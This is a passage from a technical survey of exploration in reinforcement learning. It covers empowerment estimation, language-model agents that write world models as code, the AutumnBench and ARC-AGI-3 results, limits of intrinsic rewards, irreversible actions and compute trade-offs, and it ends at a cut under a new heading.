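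*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment from stored transitions alone. The skills did not generate these data, so the estimator has to predict where each skill would lead. It does this with a recursion like the Bellman equation, in which the future states that follow $s$ consist of $s$ itself and the future states that follow its successor. Meanwhile, the method adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart. In a simulated maze, the estimates were high at junctions and low in dead ends. In a maze with teleporters, they fell sharply at each teleporter entrance, where the agent could not control its exit point. These checks are only qualitative, because the true values are too hard to compute in such environments.

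Garg and colleagues then used the finished estimator to guide exploration online. They warn that a plain empowerment reward can keep an agent in its most empowered state, because leaving would reduce its reward. Their agent instead receives a bonus for the highest empowerment anywhere on its path, including states it has already visited, so it can go to a junction, earn the bonus and move on into the side passages. The agent performed better with the bonus than without it in five of nine combinations of task and dataset, and the bonus made little difference in the others. The agent needs earlier data from the same environment, which an agent in an unknown world does not have.

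In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) learn the skills online. A classifier predicts which skill the agent is using from the skill's starting state and a later state, and each skill is rewarded for being easy to identify. How well the classifier does from a given starting state estimates how many distinct futures the agent can bring about from there. A second policy is trained with this estimate as its reward, so it learns to reach states from which many skills work. In each episode, the agent follows the second policy and then runs a skill from the state it reaches, so it practises skills in the states that the second policy favours.

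Crafter is a survival game in which an agent can gather materials, make tools and fight enemies. After a billion steps without task rewards, an agent trained with this method completed seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic method. The agent also built shelters early in training. These results depended partly on the designers' decision to count only control over the agent's inventory, because an agent that seeks control over its health could gain it by learning to make itself ill.

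The estimate is a lower bound on the true empowerment and depends on the skills the agent has practised so far. A state where the agent has not yet learned any skills can therefore appear to have no empowerment, a problem similar to the one a table of counts has with untried actions. Practising skills in the states that the second policy reaches reduces the problem, but only in those states. Both studies show that empowerment can lead an agent to useful states, but neither measured the accuracy of a transition model, so they don't show how much empowerment helps the agent learn the dynamics.

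## Language-model agents that write the transition model as a program

An agent can store a transition model as numbers, in a table of counts or a neural network, and adjust them as data arrive. A transition model can also be a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Large language models can write such programs because their training text includes a large amount of code. The agent can test the program on recorded transitions, prompt the language model to fix it when a prediction is wrong, and plan by running it.

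*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, contrasts writing the transition model as a program with asking a language model to predict every next state. Code gives the same answer each time, and people can inspect it. In some systems the language model only translates written game rules into Python, so the agent has nothing to discover. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), the language model had to find programs that reproduced recorded transitions, using a tree search over successive revisions. An exploring agent must also collect those transitions itself.

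### A program for the corridor

The whole corridor fits into a few lines of Python, with the start as room 0:

```python
def step(room, lamp, action):
    if action == "Forward":
        return min(room + 1, 10), None
    return 0, random.choice(["red", "green"])
```

One line of the program covers all twelve Forward rows of the table, so a single transition can be evidence about many rows. If we ignore the lamp's colour for now, the language model might propose six programs. In these, Forward in room 10 either keeps the agent there or returns it to the start, and Back takes the agent to the start, moves it back one room or leaves it where it is. All six fit the ten moves from the start to room 10. One more Forward rules out three of them, and one Back in room 10 leaves only the correct program. The agent needs twelve steps, while an agent with a table needs at least 68 to try each of the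 24 state-action pairs once.

The saving comes from assumptions about which rules are plausible. A seventh program, in which Back leads from room 7 to room 3, would also fit all twelve transitions. The agent avoids this mistake only if the language model doesn't propose such exceptions or the agent prefers shorter programs. These are sensible assumptions, but they aren't evidence of where Back leads from room 7.

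### WorldCoder's two requirements

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, describe an agent that writes one Python function $\hat T$ for transitions and another, $\hat R$, for rewards. The program must meet two requirements. It must reproduce every recorded transition and reward exactly, and it must allow some plan that reaches a reward. Formally, there must be actions $a_1,\dots,a_\ell$ such that

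$$s_i=\hat T(s_{i-1},a_i)\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \hat R(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)>0$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which the episode began.

The second requirement matters most before the agent has found any reward. A program in which no action earns a reward fits all the data then, and an agent that plans with it has no reason to prefer one action over another. WorldCoder rejects that program, so the language model has to guess where a reward might be and how to reach it. This is a milder form of optimism than R-max's, because WorldCoder needs only one promising plan.

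When the agent follows the plan, it either gets the reward or meets a transition that contradicts the program. Tang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for worlds without randomness. If the true program is among the candidates and the planner is perfect, the agent reaches its goal in at most

$$D\,(K+1)$$

actions. As in the bound for UCRL2, $D$ is the diameter, which is 10 in the corridor. $K$ is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one is informative, meaning that some candidate program explains all the others but not that one. Suppose the goal is room 10 and the two lamp colours count as one start. If every deterministic table is a candidate, $K$ is 22 and the bound is 230 actions. With the six programs, $K$ is 2 and the bound is 30.

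WorldCoder starts with at least ten random actions and takes 5% of its later actions at random. Whenever the program fails a requirement, the agent sends it back to the language model, GPT-4, along with transitions that the program predicts incorrectly. Among several drafts, the agent favours those that predict more of the data correctly and that it has revised fewer times.

In one MiniGrid run, the agent had to fetch a box from behind a locked door, and it had learned only how to turn from its random actions. GPT-4 guessed a rule for moving forward, and the resulting plan took the agent into the locked door. After a repair to the program, the agent tried to pick up the key by stepping onto it, which failed, and then by facing it. Later it tried to pick up the box while holding the key, and had to learn to drop the key first. It learned a correct model in no more than 100 actions. PPO, a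 standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, had not found enough rewards to learn from after 300 million actions. WorldCoder without the second requirement also failed.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the program with GPT-4 used about 400,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, and cost about $15. After that, the agent could plan any number of actions without calling GPT-4 again. ReAct, an agent that consults the language model before every action, solved only 15% of the basic levels.

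The comparison with deep reinforcement learning favors the agent because GPT-4 was trained on text about Sokoban. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned that rule too. The second requirement made little difference in Sokoban, where random actions soon reach a reward. In a set of simulated household tasks, where the program grew to more than 250 lines, the agent received no reward without this requirement.

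### Programs for noisy worlds

WorldCoder cannot model the lamp because it writes the transition model as a deterministic function, which always returns the same result for the same state and action. Pressing Back in the same state may show red one time and green another, so the agent would keep asking for repairs that cannot succeed.

A probabilistic program gives each outcome a probability instead, and the agent can score it by the total surprisal of the data, where lower is better. Suppose ten presses of Back show six reds and four greens. A program that gives both colours equal odds scores 10 bits, and one that gives red a probability of 0.6 scores 9.7. A program that stores the ten colours in order scores zero, although it has only memorised the data. The agent can detect this by testing the program on a few more presses, or it can add the length of each program to its score. Storing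 the list takes 10 bits, which removes the program's advantage. *Code World Model* (2026) cites work by Curtis and colleagues that uses a language model to write probabilistic programs for worlds the agent can observe only in part.

A single long program is hard to repair, because a change for one object may break the rules for another. *PoE-World* (2025) combines many small probabilistic programs, called experts, by multiplying their predictions:

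$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\propto\prod_i p_i(s'\mid s,a)^{w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ come from fitting the data. Suppose one expert encodes the rule that Forward advances the agent one room, and in room 10 it gives a probability of 0.9 to moving on and 0.1 to staying. A second expert, which encodes a rule about walls, gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. With both weights set to 1, the normalized product gives staying a probability of 0.92. The language model can therefore add the rule about walls without rewriting the rule about movement.

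PoE-World learned a model of Montezuma's Revenge from a brief demonstration, and the model was accurate enough for planning. This is impressive because agents usually need an enormous amount of experience to learn this game. However, because of the demonstration, the agent didn't have to reach informative places by itself, which is the hardest part.

### Choosing actions that separate programs

When several programs fit the data, the agent can look for an action whose outcome they predict differently. If the three rules for Back are equally likely, pressing Back in room 1 gives 0.92 bits of information on average, because two of the rules lead to the start from there. In room 2 all three predictions differ, so the same action gives 1.58 bits. The agent can calculate these values by running the programs. However, as with an ensemble of networks, the programs may all make the same wrong prediction,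 especially if the language model has not proposed the true rule.

*WorldLLM* (2025) searches for missing rules by using one language model to propose hypotheses about the environment and a second to assign probabilities to recorded transitions based on those hypotheses. An exploration policy then looks for transitions to which the second model assigns low probability, and the first model revises its hypotheses to explain them. Because the policy seeks high surprisal, it could keep returning to the lamp.

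Experiments chosen for disagreement do not always help. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) tested them on programs that model simulated physical tasks. The agent sampled 200 possible three-step experiments, carried out the five on which the programs disagreed most, and kept the program whose predictions were closest to the results. Over 24 combinations of task, training objective and language model, this did no better than choosing the program with the lowest error on held-out recordings. Most of the cases where it did worse were on a task with a gripper and a cube. Five short experiments provide very little data, and those with the most disagreement probably involve unusual situations, where a program can predict well by chance and still predict poorly elsewhere.

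### Tests of learning rules by acting

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds, 17 of them stochastic. An agent first explores a world without reward for as long as it chooses, and can reset it at any time. It then faces one of three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a final image, noticing when a rule changes, or reaching a given arrangement of the grid. The agent may use any kind of model, since the score depends only on its answers and actions.

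Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five language models from 2025, including o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, to represent a person making an effort. People did better in every world and on every type of task. They spent about an eighth of their distinct actions on resets and another eighth on waiting, while every model spent less than 7% on both combined. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of their previous action sequence, like an experimenter changing one thing at a time. The models also tended to keep a rule after seeing evidence against it. These results identify useful exploration habits, but the models tested are too old to show what current ones can do.

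Current scores come from *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a collection of new turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent receives no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the number of actions taken by a slightly better than median player among those who finished it. An agent that needs $a$ actions scores $(h/a)^2$, up to a cap, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Computation between actions does not affect the score.

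At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and stores its notes. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to carry forward. A provider adapter also preserves its reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports most of the later scores in this table:

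| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Memory helps because an agent that forgets which rules it has rejected must use more actions to test them again.

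The scores show that current models can discover unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people can. They are less direct evidence for writing those rules as programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model recorded game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand and used them to track the state and plan. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But its rules were notes, and the official test does not supply tools for running them as code. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the symbolic models and asks how robust the ability to build them is outside such games.

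*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, released in July by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a harness that has the model write each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.33% without it. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the model replayed any game on which it had scored below 80, using more computation, and kept the better score. Still, replays alone probably don't explain such a large gain.

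Smaller models benefit too. The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, was an early leader in the competition for systems that run offline. Its developers, Tufa Labs, went on to win the competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agent tests hypotheses in short batches of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together, so the paper does not isolate the value of the files.

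### Where programs fall short

Programs suit games on a coloured grid well because the games' designers wrote the rules as programs. WorldCoder also depends on receiving each state as a list of named objects with positions and properties, so a robot with a camera would first need a reliable way to turn images into such a list. In *Code World Model*, a coding agent instead keeps the state of a world in code, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic images.

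Some rules are also hard to write down. A program can state that a gripper holds a cube, but the contact forces depend on details that may have no short description. In *VisualPatchWorld*, two language models switched to a different gripper model for the cube task when given a library of ready-made laws, but their success over several steps did not improve.

A program can also fit the data well and still be useless for planning. In the same study, one program in which the effect of an action depended on earlier actions had a lower held-out error than any other selected program, yet an agent planning with it never reached the goal. Low error was usually a better guide, and on three tasks the program with the lowest error was also the best for planning. WorldCoder has a related weakness. Its two requirements are satisfied as soon as one plan works, so the agent then has no reason to check rules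 that the plan doesn't use.

Each repair requires more calls to a language model, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeated writing and revision can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. But thinking longer before each action can save money. With the standard harness, the same model cost about $48,000 at medium effort but $26,000 at maximum effort, because it finished the games in fewer actions.

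## What a perfect maximiser of each intrinsic reward leaves unlearned

An agent may fail to learn something because it plans badly or because it earns more intrinsic reward elsewhere. In an analysis from October 2026, Viteri and colleagues isolate the second cause. They specify how each possible world responds to every action, then work out which policies exactly maximise a given reward. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, but it makes no planning mistakes, so if another policy would have learned more, the shortfall is due to the reward.

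### Records that can stand in for other records

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by the records of actions and observations they produce. One policy explores at least as well as another if some procedure can turn its record into a faithful imitation of the record the other would have produced in the same world. The procedure's only inputs are the record and random numbers, and the same procedure must work in every possible world.

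If an agent in the corridor doesn't know the lamp's odds, a record with a thousand presses of Back can replace one with ten, because the procedure can copy ten of the colours from it. If the odds are known in advance, the procedure can generate the colours itself, and the agent doesn't need to press Back to collect them. But if the effect of Back in room 7 is unknown, the procedure cannot get it from a record that stops at room 3.

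Let $E_Q$ and $T_Q$ be the probability distributions of the available record and the target record in world $Q$. The error of the best procedure $G$, in the world where it does worst, is

$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\,\sup_Q\, d_{TV}\big(G(E_Q),\,T_Q\big)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation. A policy explores at least as well as another if it can reduce this error towards zero, for a target record of any fixed length, by collecting data for long enough. It explores strictly better if the reverse is false, and completely if it explores at least as well as every other policy. All policies start from the same point, so a complete explorer must also account for opportunities it has given up.

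*Reinforcement Learning in MDPs with Information-Ordered Policies* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ordering to reduce exploration. A shop that stocks 100 items and records its sales can calculate what it would have sold with 60, but if it sells out, it cannot tell what it would have sold with 140. Trying the largest order still under consideration therefore provides data about all the smaller ones. For policies with $d$ adjustable parameters, the algorithm's regret over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{wdT}$, up to other factors, where $w$ is the number of policies the agent must try in order to evaluate all the rest (1 in the shop example).

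### The answer or the display

The main example is the alarm machine, whose random display attracts agents that receive a count bonus. The possible worlds differ only in when the alarm rings, if it ever does. The agent's first action is an irreversible choice between inspecting the machine and playing with the display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns the display off. Display readings then alternate with alarm readings, and the agent receives the alarm readings whichever action it chose.

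Inspecting is strictly better than playing. The inspecting agent's record contains the answer and the alarm readings, and a procedure can generate the display's output from its known odds. An agent that played cannot recover the answer this way, because however long the alarm has been silent, its record fits both a world where the alarm never rings and one where it rings later. Any procedure answers with the same probabilities in both worlds, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, the error is exactly $(1-s)/2$.

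Three kinds of reward nevertheless lead the agent to play:

- With a pseudo-count bonus, an inspecting agent sees almost nothing but zeros, which earn less each time. Over 1,000 steps it collects at most 65 units of reward, while an agent that plays can collect at least 85.
- With surprisal, both first actions earn 2 bits, but each later display reading earns 1 bit if the display is on and nothing if it is off. Skipping the answer also makes the alarm more surprising. If the agent gives probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first reading, 1/8 to the second and so on, the first alarm reading earns 0.81 bits on average without inspection and 0.5 with it.
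- With empowerment, the agent has 1 bit of control over each reading of an active display, because its button determines the digit. It has no control over the alarm or a dark display.

The results for surprisal and empowerment hold at every discount factor below 1. The version of surprisal used here comes from *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis by John Aslanides. Surprisal's failure depends on randomness. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that agents seeking surprisal eventually behave optimally, by their own measure, in any computable world without randomness.

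### Occupancy, state entropy and skills

Viteri and colleagues test three other objectives in smaller worlds, each with one unknown bit that the agent can read only with its first action. After that action, the state never changes again.

Under the maximum occupancy principle, the agent chooses between reading the bit, which has one certain result in each world, and a noise action with two equally likely results. With equal weights on the entropy of actions and next states, it chooses noise twice as often as reading, the same ratio as between Back and Forward in the corridor. It reads the bit a third of the time, and the error in reproducing a reading is 1/3. With no weight on next-state entropy, it would read half the time and the error would be 1/4.

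The example for state entropy has a start state and two others. A test leads to the first of these in one world and to the second in the other, while a random move leads to either with equal probability. The test always has the same result within a world, so the random move spreads visits more evenly and an agent maximising entropy never tests. But if the agent averaged its expected visits over two equally likely worlds before calculating the entropy, it would rate the test and the random move equally.

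The third objective, from Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN), rewards skills for leading to recognisably different states and for varied actions. The agent has two skills, and with its first action it can read the bit or go to one of two labelled states. The skills must take different first actions to remain distinguishable, so at most one can read the bit. An agent that picks a skill at random therefore reads the bit at most half the time. It may never read it, because two skills that go to different labelled states score just as well.

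Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that skills learned by maximising mutual information do not include an optimal policy for every reward. However, they also prove that the distribution over these skills is the best starting point for adapting to a reward chosen by an adversary, assuming a certain method of adaptation.

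### Three bits in stages or four at once

Rewards for changes in belief do better on the alarm, but some of them fail when information arrives in stages. Suppose sixteen worlds, one for each string of four bits, are equally likely. The agent's first action determines whether it sees all four bits at once or only three, one per step, with the fourth permanently unavailable.

Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other measures of how far the agent's probabilities for the worlds move. The Brier reward adds up the squared changes, the absolute reward adds up their sizes, and the Hellinger reward adds up squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities. Without discounting, the totals are:

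| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the absolute reward, learning in stages can yield more than a single update. Each new bit removes half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others, for a total change of 1, so three bits learned one at a time yield 3. A single update yields at most 2, however much it reveals. An agent maximising the absolute or Hellinger reward therefore gives up the fourth bit, even at a discount factor of 0.9.

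Information gain and the Brier reward don't have this problem, because their expected totals depend only on the final beliefs. The expected total Brier reward is the expected rise in the sum of squared probabilities. That sum starts at 1/16 and reaches 1 if the agent learns all four bits, but only 1/2 if two worlds remain possible.

Compression progress, a descendant of Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress, can fail for a different reason. It rewards the agent for finding a shorter description of its stored data. Consider a world with two buttons, where one shows the unknown bit, the other shows a random bit, and every later observation repeats the first. Averaged over the two values of the unknown bit, both buttons produce equally varied data. If the compressor has no information about which button is which, a policy therefore gets the same expected reward under either wiring. In at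 least one wiring, some policy with the highest expected reward presses the uninformative button first.

### When belief-based rewards are enough

Viteri and colleagues prove that if the list of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability, any strict improvement in exploration increases the total undiscounted reward for both information gain and the Brier reward. No available policy therefore explores strictly better than one that maximises either reward, and if a complete explorer is available, only complete explorers achieve the maximum. The theorem applies to any total that measures the rise in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

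In the proof, if one policy's record can reproduce another's and the two policies have almost the same score, they must leave the agent with almost the same beliefs. A procedure can then also reproduce the first record from the second, with a small average error across worlds. Because the list of worlds is finite, this average limits the error in every world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.016 in any one of them.

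The last step fails for the alarm because it has infinitely many possible delays. Every policy gains 2 bits of information in total, including those that skip inspection. After ten silent alarm readings, an agent that played gives a later alarm a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, and this falls towards zero as the silence continues. But however long the agent waits, the alarm has yet to ring in some possible world, so the worst-case error stays at 1/2. Any discount factor below 1 or any fixed horizon breaks the tie between policies, because inspection provides the information sooner.

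Agents whose rewards lead them to play lose almost nothing on average in the alarm example, so it is weaker evidence against those rewards than it first appears. However, the same rewards would also lead agents to play on a machine that gave no alarm readings afterwards, and they would then never learn anything about the alarm.

The theorem holds for some infinite lists. For information gain, it is enough that every sequence of worlds in the list has a subsequence that converges to a world in the list, that each world has positive probability, and that the prior has finite entropy. The alarm list fails this condition because machines that answer "yes" and ring later and later approach a faulty machine that answers "yes" and never rings, which is not in the list. Adding the faulty machine with positive probability would restore the guarantee. But the condition excludes an agent with a Dirichlet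 prior, which spreads its probability over a continuum of transition tables and gives each one a probability of zero.

### A score built from the errors themselves

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that needs no prior. They list target records $T_1,T_2,\dots$ that together approximate everything an agent could observe in a finite number of steps, and define

$$J(\pi)=1-\sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi)$$

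where $\ell_j$ is the error that remains in reproducing target $j$ however long the agent collects data, and the positive weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Every strict improvement in exploration reduces at least one error and increases none, so it raises the score, even when the list of worlds is infinite. The weights still matter, because they determine which errors the agent accepts when it cannot remove them all.

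No algorithm can compute this score for every policy. Suppose an agent can either wait or reveal an unknown bit. Its policy is to run a computer program one step further each turn and reveal the bit only if the program halts. If the program ever halts, the policy gets the same score as revealing the bit at once, and otherwise it gets the same score as waiting forever. Computing the score would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Undiscounted information gain has the same limitation here. A good policy can still be easy to find, since revealing the bit at once is best.

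Viteri and colleagues tested simplified versions of the score on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. Each policy collected three observations, and they measured its largest error in reproducing any of the 32,768 four-step plans. The policy that minimised average error on three-step plans did better than the Brier-reward policy in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. But another policy minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy. It did better than the average-error policy in 15 sets and worse in six.

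The advantage also depended on the amount of data. In another test, each method had to reproduce six fixed three-step records with an error of at most 0.02. With four observations, the Brier reward succeeded in 6 sets and both versions of the new score succeeded in 4. With five observations, the Brier reward succeeded in 10 sets and the two versions of the new score succeeded in 14 and 16.

In an earlier benchmark with ten sets of worlds, the new score tied with the Brier reward five times and lost to it five times. That benchmark measured how accurately an agent could answer yes-or-no questions about which world it was in. The 22-set tests instead measured reproduction error, which is close to what the new score minimises, and Viteri and colleagues designed that comparison after inspecting the cases. They do not claim that the score is better in general.

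### Choices that cannot be undone

Sometimes no reward can produce complete exploration. Suppose a world has two unknown bits, and the agent's first action reveals one and makes the other permanently unavailable. If the agent reads the first bit with probability $s$, its errors for the two bits are $(1-s)/2$ and $s/2$. These errors always add up to 1/2, so the agent can reduce one only by increasing the other, and no policy can learn both bits.

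How much an explorer fails to learn depends on the structure of the irreversible moves. In Loxley's 5-by-5 maze with three traps, a nearly optimal explorer still had 143 of the initial 464 bits left to learn after 400 steps. It could enter only one trap, so it never sampled ten rows of the table, which account for about 46 of those bits. In a similar maze with two one-way squares instead of traps, only 39.2 bits remained. The agent could study each region before moving to the next, and it spent 127 steps in the first, 113 in the second and 160 in the third.

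An agent can also fail to recognise that a move is irreversible. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) constructs two worlds that have the same average predictions, but a shortcut can permanently trap the agent in only one of them. A planner that uses only average predictions must act the same way in both. With episodes of 100 time units, a 20-unit crossing and a 20% chance of the trap, its losses in the two worlds add up to at least 8 units.

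When rewards are at stake, one wrong experiment can lower them permanently. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further information, no agent can guarantee that it will choose correctly. The problem does not arise if the environment can be reset, mistakes are recoverable, or the agent already knows what is safe.

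Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a broader result about agents that eventually act as well as possible from their current situation, in any computable environment. If no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent must keep trying everything. With probability 1, any given event then either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, it ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself.

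Both groups propose a mentor who can act for the agent or show it what to do. Cohen and colleagues' agent is more likely to hand over control when it expects exploration to be informative. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to infinitely many states by letting the agent transfer knowledge between similar ones. Their bound on average regret shrinks slowly in high dimensions. With ten state variables, halving it takes about four million times as many steps.

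### From exact optima to trained agents

The alarm choice is permanent, but most trained agents can reset. If an agent could restart the same machine and chose among its three buttons at random in the first ten episodes, it would have only about a 2% chance of never pressing the inspection button. Once it had inspected, its model could learn the answer from the stored data, even if its policy later stopped inspecting. Viteri and colleagues also distinguish what an optimal policy collects from what an agent has already seen during training.

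Experiments confirm that a reward with a bad optimum can still produce useful models. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic objectives in agents based on DreamerV3. Each agent was trained without task rewards, then its world model was tested on how well it supported particular tasks. Objectives based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress did best overall. Plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, a version of the survival game Crafter, even though exact maximisers of surprisal choose the display over the answer on the alarm machine. Many objectives based on state entropy or on control and skills did no better in Craftax than random exploration.

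These results are consistent with the proofs, because Craftax has no device that offers endless known randomness in exchange for a permanent loss of information, and the results measure task performance, not the ability to reproduce every possible record. Even in Craftax, the best agent scored only 51% as much as one trained on the task reward.

The proofs are most useful for identifying which failures further training can fix. More training may help an agent that neglects something because its policy is still poor, but on the alarm machine, an agent that gets better at maximising surprisal inspects less often. The positive theorem isn't guaranteed to hold for an agent that uses an ensemble of five networks, because it assumes exact beliefs about a list of possible worlds that includes the true one, and the ensemble only roughly approximates those beliefs.

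## Trading model accuracy against interaction and computation

An exploring agent pays for a better model with interactions and with computation, and it can often save on one by spending more on the other. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, combine the two in a single budget:

$$F=C+\delta D$$

Here $C$ is the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, $D$ is the number of interactions, and $\delta$ is the amount of computation treated as equivalent to one interaction. It is large for a robot that needs supervision and small for a fast simulator. Model accuracy is not in the budget because it matters only for the performance it makes possible, now or on later tasks.

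### What each part costs

One sweep of value iteration over a full table takes $S^2A$ multiplications, or 288 for the corridor. Storing only the next states that can occur reduces this to 36. Distant rewards require more sweeps. With a discount factor of 0.99, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote needed about 250 sweeps over roughly 94,000 combinations of position, energy and belief.

Prioritised sweeping, which Moore and Atkeson introduced in 1993, saves computation when a new observation changes only a few rows. The agent keeps a queue of states, ordered by how much their values are likely to change. It updates the state at the front, then adds the states that lead to it. If the value of room 10 rises, ten full sweeps take 120 state updates to carry the change back to the start, while working backwards from room 9 takes 11.

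The time needed to refit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data makes refitting take eight times as long. Approximations can shorten training considerably. In a small regression example, Caron and colleagues trained a sparse version of one kernel model more than 15 times faster than the exact version.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of networks in an ensemble and the length of a rollout. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a plan uses 3 networks, 32 candidate action sequences, 12 steps and 2 rounds of search, which makes 2,304 predictions and takes about 19 milliseconds on a laptop. Correcting for overlapping information, as *CIG* does, adds little computation. With five networks, 15 steps and 200 latent dimensions, the correction takes about 230,000 operations,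 while running the networks takes about 11 million if each has 150,000 weights.

Empowerment scales worst because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the length of the action sequences. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to evaluate 3,125 five-step sequences separately in every state, and they judged that ten-step sequences would take too much computation.

| Part of the agent | Computation | Effect on interactions |
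|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | $S^2A$ per sweep | 1,360 steps to test every pair in the corridor 20 times, against at least 41,000 with random actions |
| Prioritised sweeping | One state at a time, plus a queue | Same saving as value iteration |
| Exact Gaussian process, $N$ observations | $N^3$ to refit, $N^2$ per uncertainty estimate | Steady behaviour on a pendulum after 3 episodes, against 23 to 165 for R-max on a grid |
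| Ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ times one network | Success on rare-reward tasks where agents without an uncertainty bonus failed |
| Rollouts of $H$ steps | $H$ predictions per network and candidate | Plan2Explore's cheetah scored 784, against 9 when it could plan only one step beyond its data |
| $n$-step empowerment | $A^n$ sequences per state | No measured saving in learning the dynamics |

The last column draws on different tests, so it does not rank the methods.

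### How often to replan

An agent following a plan made several steps ago ignores everything it has observed since, but each new plan requires another search. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target. They trained ten sets of models and tested each on the same 64 tasks. Agents completed an average of 33.7 tasks when they replanned at every step, 16.8 when they replanned every four steps, and 12.9 when they replanned every six.

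Much of the benefit came from the extra searching. Agents that replanned every four steps but used eight rounds of search instead of two completed 34.2 tasks for about the same total computation. Using that computation for four times as many candidates was less effective, at 23.5 tasks. Even a planner that used the simulator in place of a learned model fell from 60 tasks to 42 when it replanned every four steps, a drop that prediction errors cannot explain. The comparison with eight rounds is less certain than the others because Zhang and colleagues did not plan it in advance and the difference could be anywhere from 5.5 tasks worse to 6.7 better.

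One refinement is to replan only when something looks wrong, such as when the networks disagree or the block is not where the plan predicted. Zhang and colleagues tried four such rules. At settings fixed beforehand, none completed clearly more tasks than replanning equally often at random moments. Some rules did better at lower thresholds, but none clearly beat a replanning schedule taken from a different task, so the advantage probably came from replanning more often early in the episode.

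The best planning frequency also depends on the task. In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), planning at every step performed about 20% better on average than planning every five steps, but most of that gain came from a few cases in which infrequent planning failed badly. In most experiments, planning every five steps reduced performance only slightly and saved a lot of time.

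### Searching at each decision or training a policy

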